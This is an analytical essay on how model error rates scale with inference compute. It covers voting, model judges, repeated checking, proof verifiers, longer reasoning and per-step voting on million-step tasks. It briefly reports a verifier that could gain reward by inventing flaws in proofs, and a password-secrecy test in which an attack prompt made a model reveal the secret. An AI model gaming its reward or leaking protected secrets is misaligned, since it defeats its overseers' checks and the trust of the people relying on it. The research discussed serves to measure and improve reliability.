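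The assumption about pairs is strict, since a single wrong answer that the judge prefers to right ones can win the tournament. Chen and colleagues also propose a league, which compares each candidate with K randomly chosen opponents and returns the one with the highest average win rate. The league only works if the model sometimes produces a right answer whose average win rate against the model's typical answers exceeds that of every wrong answer by some margin. This assumption allows the judge to be consistently wrong about particular pairs, but it fails if a wrong answer beats most others. Each of the two assumptions can hold when the other fails.

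On the GPQA science questions, a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored 45% with one answer and 55% with a knockout tournament among 64 candidate answers. Chen and colleagues then selected the questions on which the model sometimes gave the right answer and seemed to prefer it in comparisons. In new tournaments on these questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% before levelling off. The selection used estimates from earlier tournaments, so it probably included some questions that did not meet both conditions. Stricter selection brought accuracy closer to 100%.

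The gains also varied by subject. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing two engineering solutions helps a model find the faulty step, but that comparing answers to a philosophy question adds little if the model doesn't know the relevant fact. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that pairwise selection even lowered success, from 80.5% to 73.0%, on a writing task that required the model to use every concept in a given list.

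### Fifty verdicts on each of 200 answers

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested repeated verdicts on a larger scale with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. For each problem, the model wrote 200 solutions and gave 50 verdicts on each. The system returned the solution with the most approvals and used pairwise comparisons when the leading solutions were nearly tied. On 15 AIME problems, the model solved one with a single answer, four with a vote over 200 answers and eight with the verdicts. On 500 MATH problems, the three methods solved 426, 460 and 467.

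On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, which a vote would have returned. The judge approved the right solution in 98% of its verdicts and the answer 1 in 36%. It also approved the wrong answer 6 in 76% of its verdicts, so the system succeeded only because it ranked the candidates by approval rate instead of accepting the first to win a majority.

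Zhao and colleagues also found that, on problems with at least one right candidate, the judge chose correctly more often as the number of candidates grew, even though it also had more wrong answers to choose from. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution that is also clearly written, and so has a high approval rate.

In a separate test with 20 verdicts per solution, the judge still accepted 17% of the wrong MATH solutions and rejected 14% of the right ones. Since 20 verdicts average out much of the randomness, most of the remaining error is probably systematic. A different judging procedure could reduce it. On AIME, asking the judge to rewrite the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before judging lowered the two error rates from 12% and 11% to 7% each. Splitting the solution into parts and checking each in a separate conversation raised both rates.

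Zhao and colleagues also compared single verdicts with a vote over five on a set of difficult cases they had assembled. OpenAI's o1-preview recognised 69% of the wrong answers with one verdict and 79% with five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 22.5% with one and only 17.5% with five, because its usual verdict on many of these answers was to approve them. In both models, voting strengthened the judge's usual verdict, whether that verdict was right or wrong. The percentages don't apply to ordinary use of current models, because the models tested are old and the cases were drawn from those that Gemini 1.5 Pro had found difficult.

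The full search produced about 130 million tokens for each AIME problem, which would have cost about $650 at the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten verdicts reduced this to $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge reduced it to $12. With the cheaper judge, the system solved 456 of the MATH problems, fewer than a simple vote over the same number of answers did.

### Repeated Checking with Regeneration

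A system can also check one reply at a time and write a new one whenever too few checkers approve. Watts and Sokol call this Repeated Checking with Regeneration in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, presented at a workshop in August 2026. They choose the number of checkers n and the required number of approvals k to reach a desired failure rate at the lowest cost.

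Repeated checking by a model was tested on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a simple algebra problem, then a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. The model then gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to keep a password secret, but one attack prompt made it reveal the password in 11 of 50 trials. The checkers were the same models or came from the same model family.

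Watts and Sokol collected 50 verdicts on each reply and estimated the failure rate in two ways. The simpler estimate uses only the average approval rates, which in the algebra task were 73% for right replies and 21% for wrong ones. The other uses a separate approval rate for each sampled reply, so it accounts for wrong replies that the checker approves unusually often. In both estimates, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly linearly as the amount of inference increases, but with different slopes.

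| | Algebra task | Password task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Extra cost of a tenfold reduction, average rates | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra cost of a tenfold reduction, separate rates | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Failure rate measured with six checkers | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Failure rate predicted from average rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate predicted from separate rates | 17.2% | 4.2% |

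The costs are multiples of the cost of one unchecked reply. The measurements come from 1,000 accepted replies per task, and both methods predicted them fairly well. In the password task, the 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 4.5% narrowly excludes the prediction based on average rates, which suggests some bad replies passed more easily than others.

Watts and Sokol report that they required four of the six checkers to approve. However, their formula gives the printed predictions only if the threshold is three. With a threshold of four, it predicts a failure rate of 3.7% in the algebra task. The system accepted 42% of the replies in that task, which also fits a threshold of three. The experiment appears to have used a lower threshold than the one described.

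Watts and Sokol extend the lines to estimate that the method could reach one failure in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked reply in the algebra task and 160 times in the password task. Samples of 100 and 50 replies are too small to support this estimate. Suppose that one algebra reply in 1,000 contains an error and the checkers approve it as readily as a correct reply. The failure rate then can't fall below about 0.26%, however many checkers vote, and a sample of 100 replies would contain no such error 90% of the time.

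Watts and Sokol's proof that the probability of failure falls exponentially with the amount of computation assumes that the reply with the highest approval rate is a right one. This assumption is weaker than requiring the judge to reject every wrong reply more often than not, because the system can set its threshold above the approval rate of the most convincing wrong reply. But if only one reply in 10,000 has an approval rate higher than that wrong reply's, the system has to write about 10,000 replies to find one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the assumption when there are so many possible replies.

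### Proofs that must pass 64 checks

Checking a proof written in ordinary language is a natural use for a model judge, because a reported flaw can itself be checked. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) built a proof-writing system around this idea in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the flaws, so they trained a second checker to decide whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade.

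With a reliable second checker, one confirmed flaw outweighs any number of approvals, much as one successful base in the Miller–Rabin test shows that a number is composite. If a single check finds a real flaw only 10% of the time, 64 independent checks all miss it with probability 0.9^64, or 0.12%. Shao and colleagues used this to label new training proofs automatically. A proof received a low grade only if the second checker confirmed, by majority vote, enough of the analyses that gave that grade. It received full marks only if no analysis found a real flaw.

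They also trained the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work, because it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors. The finished model both writes and assesses proofs. For hard problems, it starts with 64 proofs and produces 64 analyses of each. It then takes the 64 proofs with the highest scores, selects eight analyses of each, preferably ones that report problems, and writes a revised proof from each pair of proof and analysis. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

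Passing 64 checks is strong evidence against a flaw that the verifier detects reasonably often, but much weaker evidence against one it detects 1% of the time, since a proof with such a flaw passes all 64 checks with probability 53%. The search can also produce more than 8,000 revised proofs, which gives wrong proofs more chances to pass. If each of 8,000 wrong proofs had an approval rate of 90%, about nine would pass all 64 checks.

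Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90.

The model's verdicts on these problems agreed well with the mathematicians' grades. All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed every check, and for the others the model usually identified real faults in its own proof. But even if none of the accepted proofs was wrong, 20 cases are too few to rule out a false acceptance rate of 10%.

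### Choosing the number of checks

Before adding more verdicts, one should test the judge on answers known to be right or wrong. These should come from the model the system will use and include wrong answers that look convincing. If a program can check the answers instead, the judge may be unnecessary. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that their system solved 99.0% of a set of block-stacking problems with either a plan checker or a model judge, but used less than a sixth as many tokens with the plan checker.

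The judge should give many separate verdicts on each labelled answer, say 50, in fresh conversations and at a temperature above zero. Its average approval rate is t for the right answers and f for the wrong ones. The approval rates of individual wrong answers matter more than f itself, because a few with rates near 100% limit what repetition can achieve.

A simple test for shared error is to count how many wrong answers pass two checks in a row. With f = 5% and 1,000 wrong answers, about 2.5 should pass twice if all have the same approval rate, about 12 in the mixed case from the first table, and 50 if the judge misses the same flaws every time. A test for dependence between the calls themselves is whether one verdict on an answer predicts the next better than that answer's approval rate does. The calls might be dependent if they share a conversation, a cached result or a faulty search.

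Given the separate approval rates, a program can calculate the failure rate and compute needed for every combination of n and k, and pick the one that meets the target with the least compute. The best choice is not always a majority. With p = 0.3, t = 0.95, f = 0.05, purely random errors and one call for each answer or verdict, accepting on two approvals out of two leaves 0.64% wrong answers and takes 11 calls on average. Two out of three leaves 1.7% and takes 13. The stricter rule takes fewer calls because wrongly rejecting a right answer only means drawing another one. When right answers are rare or take a lot of compute to generate, a more lenient threshold can be better. Running the checks one after another and stopping once the outcome is certain reduces the number of calls further.

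The chosen values of n and k then need to be tested on new labelled answers, because they may have worked well on the first sample only by chance. If convincing wrong answers still pass, more verdicts from the same judge won't remove them. It may help to give the judge more information (such as the project's code in the SWE-bench test), have it compare answers side by side, or add a second judge that misses different flaws.

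## Longer reasoning compared with more samples

Voting and checking select among a model's answers without changing the success probability p. A model can also use extra inference compute to reason for longer before it answers, which lets it detect a wrong step and try something else. Independent samples cannot correct one another in this way. Longer reasoning can therefore raise p from below one half to above it and fix a systematic error that voting would reinforce.

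### How a review changes p

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and is right with probability 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B. A vote over many samples would almost always be right on A and wrong on B. Now let the model review its answer before returning it. On both questions, each review corrects a wrong answer with probability u = 0.3 and spoils a right one with probability v = 0.1. The probability of a right answer after a review is

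p′ = p(1 − v) + (1 − p)u.

On question B, one review raises p from 0.3 to 0.48, and a second raises it to 0.588. A vote over twice-reviewed answers now converges to the right answer on both questions.

If u and v stay the same, the probability after n reviews is

pₙ = p* + (p₀ − p*)(1 − u − v)ⁿ, where p* = u/(u + v).

Each review here removes 40% of the remaining distance to p*, so the probability of a correct answer approaches p* exponentially. But p* is 0.75, so the error of a single chain levels off at 25% however long it gets. If the model never recognises its mistake on some question, u is zero for that question and more reviews can only increase the error.

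A review raises the probability p of a correct answer only if (1 − p)u is greater than pv, where u is the probability that the review corrects a wrong answer and v is the probability that it spoils a right one. This condition is harder to meet when p is higher. At p = 0.9, u must be more than nine times v.

### What changed after 2023

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that two early language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, became less accurate when they reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback. Some earlier successes with self-correction had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising, which amounts to having a perfect verifier.

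Developers have since trained models to reason at length. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes many chains of reasoning, and training makes those that end in a correct answer more likely. Training therefore tends to make models check their work more often if checking fixes more answers than it spoils. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that much of the benefit of this training comes from letting models use longer outputs productively.

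Many systems also get feedback from the task itself. In the ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says the defining theme of the 2025 competition was the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle. The system can run each version of the program on the example grids and see where it fails, whereas the models of 2023 could not test their own arguments this way.

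When models revise their reasoning, they can still abandon a correct hypothesis or keep a wrong one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found both errors in the two models' reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Both models scored below 0.5%, though newer models do far better.

### Error at different effort settings

Adjustable reasoning effort lets researchers compare a single model's error at several costs. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 at three effort levels on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. The error was 37.8% at low effort ($1.68 per task), 28.3% at medium ($2.39) and 27.9% at high ($2.74).

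Extrapolating from the low and medium points gives an error at high effort of 24.7% if the score rises with the logarithm of cost, 25.3% if the error falls as a power of cost, and 24.6% if it falls exponentially. The measured error was higher than all three, so the curve flattens sooner than in any of these fits. But the costs differ by less than a factor of two and the gap amounts to a few puzzles, so these results are not enough to determine which shape is right.

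The newer Claude Opus 5 also shows signs of an error floor. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), moving from high to maximum effort reduced the error on ARC-AGI-2 from 11.7% to 9.6%, but left it at 2.5% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. On the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the model failed four at both settings and a fifth only at maximum effort. Repeated runs would show whether those four are systematic errors. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that the curves for reasoning models typically approach a limit as thinking time increases.

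On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, more effort per move often made GPT-6 Astra's whole run cheaper. The table uses figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and gives the shortfall from a perfect score in percentage points. The score also depends on how many actions the model needed, so the shortfall is not exactly an error probability. The results cover two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

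| Reasoning effort | Shortfall, Standard | Total cost, Standard | Shortfall, Provider Adapter | Total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.8 | $49,791 | 3.3 | $23,457 |
| low | 82.5 | $38,166 | 2.0 | $21,298 |
| medium | 61.4 | $48,090 | 1.6 | $19,285 |
| high | 45.2 | $40,705 | 0.1 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 40.7 | $37,317 | 1.6 | $18,147 |
| max | 37.3 | $26,098 | 1.4 | $17,332 |

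These errors don't follow any of the usual curves when plotted against cost, because the most expensive runs are among the worst. This is probably because a model wastes fewer moves when it reasons more before each one. Measuring only the length of a single reply would miss this saving.

Preserving the reasoning helped more than raising the effort. At maximum effort, it cut the shortfall from 37.3 points to 1.4 and the cost by a third. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher with fewer output tokens when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. A model can correct a long chain of reasoning only if it still has access to the earlier part.

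### What Ord's million-fold cost refers to

Ord is often cited for the claim that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This figure is for training compute. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he takes it from a 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, in which test loss is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of training compute. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

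The test loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it does not measure the share of wrong answers. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical (geometric mean) value of q rises about twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%. Even an ideal model would have a loss above zero, because nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord argues that a chart of scores with compute on a logarithmic axis cannot show that a reasoning model does better than repeated sampling. Developers often use these charts, where a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Repeated sampling produces similar lines, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments. Ord found the same logarithmic pattern in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on hard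 mathematics problems.

Ord reads the chart for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as showing that 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to about 80%. The error therefore halved twice, from 80% to 20%, and a halving took ten times the compute on average. That is a large increase, but far less than a millionfold one. The straight line must also bend soon afterwards, because the first tenfold increase cut the error from 80% to 50% and the second cut it to 20%, so a third at the same rate would take it below zero. The middle of such a chart is therefore a poor guide to how much compute an error of one in a million would require.

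Epoch AI's main reply is that the price of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% accuracy in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

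Falling prices weaken the complaint about cost but don't change the shape of the curve. Suppose each halving of the error probability kept requiring ten times the compute, and the price of compute fell tenfold every year. The error probability achievable on a fixed budget would then halve each year, and would take about 17 years to fall from one in ten to one in a million.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that logarithmic returns could still be worth paying for if a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says that his objection is about exploding costs, and that a benchmark that ignores cost may barely show the problem. The writer Gwern, commenting on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, thought that search at inference time "asymptotes hard" and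 that one soon needs a smarter model instead. He thought the long searches were most useful as training data for that model.

### Equal budgets

Experiments that give longer reasoning and repeated sampling the same number of tokens have produced conflicting results about which is better. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five openly available models on three reasoning benchmarks. Chains that built on previous attempts beat a vote over independent chains in 95.6% of the configurations, by as much as 46.7%.

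*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that reasoning worked better, on a task that takes many turns. At each turn, Gemma 3 either reasoned before answering or answered directly several times and took a vote, using about the same number of tokens. Voting did slightly better than a single direct answer but far worse than reasoning. If a model needs intermediate steps to reach an answer, p is low without them, and voting does not add them.

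In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), with 16,000 tokens per question, sampling several shorter chains in parallel was about 22% more accurate than repeatedly extending one chain, and about 47% more accurate than forcing one chain to an exact length. It was only 10.1% more accurate than the model's ordinary reasoning. Much of the larger gaps therefore comes from the accuracy lost by forcing the model to continue.

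The usual way to force a model to reason for longer is to block the marker that ends its reasoning and add the word "Wait". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that accuracy rose clearly with more reasoning and continued to rise somewhat when the program blocked the marker two, four or six times. Adding "Wait" doesn't make the model better at finding its mistakes. A model trained to reason for longer may gain much more from the same number of tokens.

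These results are easier to reconcile if lengthening a chain raises accuracy a lot at first and then has little effect. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a small reasoning model stopped improving on AIME 2024 beyond 32,000 tokens. Accuracy kept rising when the same budget was divided among several chains, which the model then combined into one answer. This method beat a majority vote by 4.3% on average for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 2.0% for one with 7 billion. Taking a vote over several of these combined answers raised accuracy further.

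One long chain and several shorter ones can use the same number of tokens but differ in waiting time and computation. Separate chains can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the longest one. A single long chain takes more computation per token as it grows, because most models compute each new token from all the earlier ones.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

The formula for reviews predicts that accuracy will fall on questions where p starts above p*, because each review spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. In the example above, accuracy on an easy question would fall from 95% to 87% after one review and to 82% after two.

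The 2025 paper Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute assembled tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, such as simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. Some models focused more on those details when they reasoned for longer. The tasks were designed to bring out this weakness, so they do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Models from 2026 show smaller reversals on tasks that weren't designed to produce them. Claude Opus 5 failed six of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at maximum effort, including three it had solved at high effort. More than twice as many tasks went from failed at high effort to solved at maximum effort, so the extra effort still helped overall. Some of these changes are probably random, since there is only one result per setting. The drop for GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% at low effort, is less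 likely to be chance. On the Provider Adapter, it scored slightly higher at low effort than with no reasoning.

Testing for this problem requires running the same questions at several effort settings. Comparing long and short replies at a single setting is misleading because models usually write more on harder questions, so the long replies would be wrong more often even if the extra reasoning helped.

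### Choosing and combining the two

The choice between longer reasoning and more samples depends on how the model's answers to each question are distributed. One can measure this by taking 50 or 100 samples per question at two effort settings, on questions with known answers. More samples are the better choice when the right answer is already the most common, or when it is rare but a good verifier is available. If most samples agree on the same wrong answer, longer reasoning is worth trying.

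Another reason to allow longer reasoning before drawing more samples is that some replies reach the token limit before the model has finished. If the same wrong answer is the most common one at both settings, the model may lack a fact or a tool, and neither longer reasoning nor more samples will probably help.

The two methods work well together when reasoning first raises p above one half and a vote then removes the random errors that remain. The table continues the example with questions A and B and assumes that a review takes as much compute as the original answer. Hoeffding's bound gives the number of chains needed for an error of at most 1% on both questions.

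| Reviews per chain | p on A | p on B | Chains needed | Total cost, in single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 30.0% | no number is enough | – |
| 1 | 72.0% | 48.0% | no number is enough | – |
| 2 | 73.2% | 58.8% | 298 | 894 |
| 3 | 73.9% | 65.3% | 99 | 396 |
| 5 | 74.6% | 71.5% | 50 | 300 |
| 10 | 75.0% | 74.7% | 38 | 418 |

Five reviews take the least compute here. With fewer, question B is so close to a tie that the vote needs many more chains. Beyond five, p rises too little to make up for the longer reasoning. Real values of u and v differ between questions, so the best length has to be measured.

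Some products also combine longer reasoning with multiple agents without taking a vote. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's ultra setting coordinates several agents working in parallel on one complex task. Dividing the work can finish the task sooner, but if each agent does a different part, there are no other answers for that part to outvote a mistake.

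## Correcting each step of a long task

When each step of a task depends on the one before, an uncorrected mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. It then completes n steps correctly with probability

(1 − e)^n.

At an error rate of e = 1% per step, a model completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. It has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/e steps, or 69 steps at this error rate. To complete about a million steps with probability 90%, it needs an error rate of one in ten million per step.

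### Whether models behave this way

Yann LeCun used this formula to argue that models that write one token at a time are unreliable for long answers. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

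Suppose a language model that is on track goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 9%. By the formula for repeated reviews, the chance of being on track approaches 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, as the number of steps grows. Without recovery, it would approach zero. The calculation assumes that recovery is possible, but an agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email. Miranda proposes testing whether a mathematical model of this kind describes systems that use a proof checker, but reports no results.

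Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5 to 10% of tokens are key decisions, and that the model almost never gets the rest wrong. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, each with error probability e_key, the chance that the text is correct is roughly (1 − e_key)^k. This chance falls slowly with n if k grows slowly. With a 1% error rate on key tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time if it has 100 key tokens, but only 0.004% of the time if it has 1,000. If key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, the decline is still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k grows more slowly than n, which is plausible for an essay but not for a calculation in which every line counts.

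Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, measured the decline on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers, with about 200,000 prompts to three models. They report that (1 − r)^n fits the data badly. They suggest that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs earlier tokens, build up over the text until they pass a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. For a task of length c, this gives an accuracy of

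γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ is the incomplete gamma function, r is a noise rate and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks, then drops, and on very long tasks falls only as a power of c.

The formula fitted most of the results well. It did not fit at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model follow a fixed procedure. One of the eight tasks was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed on long sequences of moves even though Raju and Netrapalli gave the models an explicit algorithm, so the models failed at carrying out the plan rather than at finding one.

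### Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

Measurements on more varied work come from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on their own. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR's fitted curve predicts success half the time. The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then h · (1/4)^(1/β).

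Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If its error rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours. So the model seems to fail on short tasks much more often than a constant error rate would imply.

A few odd failures on short tasks explain part of this gap. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. A constant error rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which is not far off.

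Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). A κ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a κ below 1 means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a κ below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and the human experts had about 0.37. Ord had earlier proposed a constant rate, but this analysis convinced him that he was wrong.

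The table compares the three shapes for a model that succeeds half the time at some reference length.

| Task length, relative to the 50% length | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 | Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 84% | practically 100% | 74% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 94% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 35% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6% |

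On short tasks, the two alternatives depart from the constant rate in opposite directions. This is probably because Raju and Netrapalli varied the length of one uniform task, while METR's tasks differ in much more than length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

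Such a mixture can make the average failure rate fall over time even if no single task gets safer as it goes on. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.1% on half of the tasks and 2% on the other half. The average starts at 1.05%. After 100 steps, 87% of the tasks still on track are from the easier half, and the average has dropped to 0.34%. A κ below 1 is therefore weak evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

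The data provide very little evidence about high reliability. With a constant rate, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would reach 99% on tasks of ten minutes. With κ = 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of 37 seconds. METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that METR's curve gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

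### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced compounding errors long before language models. In 1956, John von Neumann published a proof that a machine can compute reliably even if its parts sometimes fail at random, no matter how many parts a signal passes through in a row. He computed each intermediate result several times and took a vote at every stage to keep errors from building up.

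The parts that take the vote can fail too. Suppose each of three copies of a signal is wrong with probability x, independently, and the voting part gives the wrong output with probability ε. The result is then wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

If ε = 1% and x starts at 5%, one vote reduces the error to 1.7%, and further votes bring it down to about 1.03%, where it stays. If ε is above 1/6, errors build up despite the voting until the signal is lost. Later proofs showed that replacing s perfect parts takes roughly s log s unreliable ones.

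An ordinary program can count a language model's votes with practically no error. But the model may get the same step wrong every time, unlike von Neumann's parts, which failed at random.

### One step per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi with a system called MAKER. Each call to the model handles a single step, and its prompt contains only the instructions and the current state. The system samples replies for that step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes that answer on to the next step.

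If every step had the same error rate e, splitting the task would not help by itself, because all n steps would succeed with probability (1 − e)^n either way. Splitting would help if errors build up over a long text, as Raju and Netrapalli propose. In the table's example with q = 2, a single reply of the reference length succeeds half the time, but four fresh replies, each a quarter of that length, all succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Splitting also makes each step short enough for the system to vote on.

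Suppose a step has only two possible answers, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. If the right answer wins, the race contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k)(1 − p)^j. Swapping every vote gives a race that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(j+k)p^j. The right outcome is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. The right answer therefore wins with probability

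1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and a task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s.

If 1% of replies are wrong, each extra vote in the required lead, k, multiplies the odds of a right decision by 99. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. With k = 2, the system would almost certainly make at least one error. It would finish without an error 34% of the time with k = 3 and about 99% of the time with k = 4.

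A step takes about k/(2p − 1) replies on average. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total number of replies grows as s ln s. The table gives the smallest lead needed for the whole task to succeed with at least 95% probability.

| Error rate of one reply | Lead needed for 1,048,575 steps | Replies per step | Lead needed for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 4 |
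| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 | 28 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 | 59 |
| 49% | 421 | 21,050 | 593 |

A plurality vote on whole answers would not work here, because two answers of a million moves each would almost never match. Meyerson and colleagues' formula assumes that computation is proportional to the number of steps written. By that formula, giving each call 100 steps takes about twice as much computation as giving it one, if the error rate is 1% per step. Giving it 1,000 steps takes about 17,000 times as much, because few replies get every step right.

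### A million moves

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of steps to estimate their error rates and the cost of the whole task. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. More capable reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if they had made no errors. The error rate per step hardly changed as the number of disks in the puzzle increased.

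The prompt contained the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and replies counted as the same vote only if both matched exactly.

The system discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or not in the required format, and sampled another. In long replies, the model had usually misread the position and kept contradicting itself. The error rate was around 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens and around 0.1% for shorter ones. If a share v of the replies passes this filter, the system has to sample 1/v times as many replies on average.

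With k = 3, the system chose the correct move at all 1,048,575 steps. For an error rate of one in 1,000 on every step, the formula gives a 99.9% probability of this outcome, but a single flawless run cannot confirm a probability that high.

### Steps that are harder than the rest

The formula assumes that every step has the same p. Steps with a lower p would show up as double errors, where the first two replies are both wrong. If errors were spread evenly, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected at most one or two double errors in the whole run. They found many more when they accepted long replies and used a program to repair faulty formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of double errors, which mattered more than the small improvement in the average error rate.

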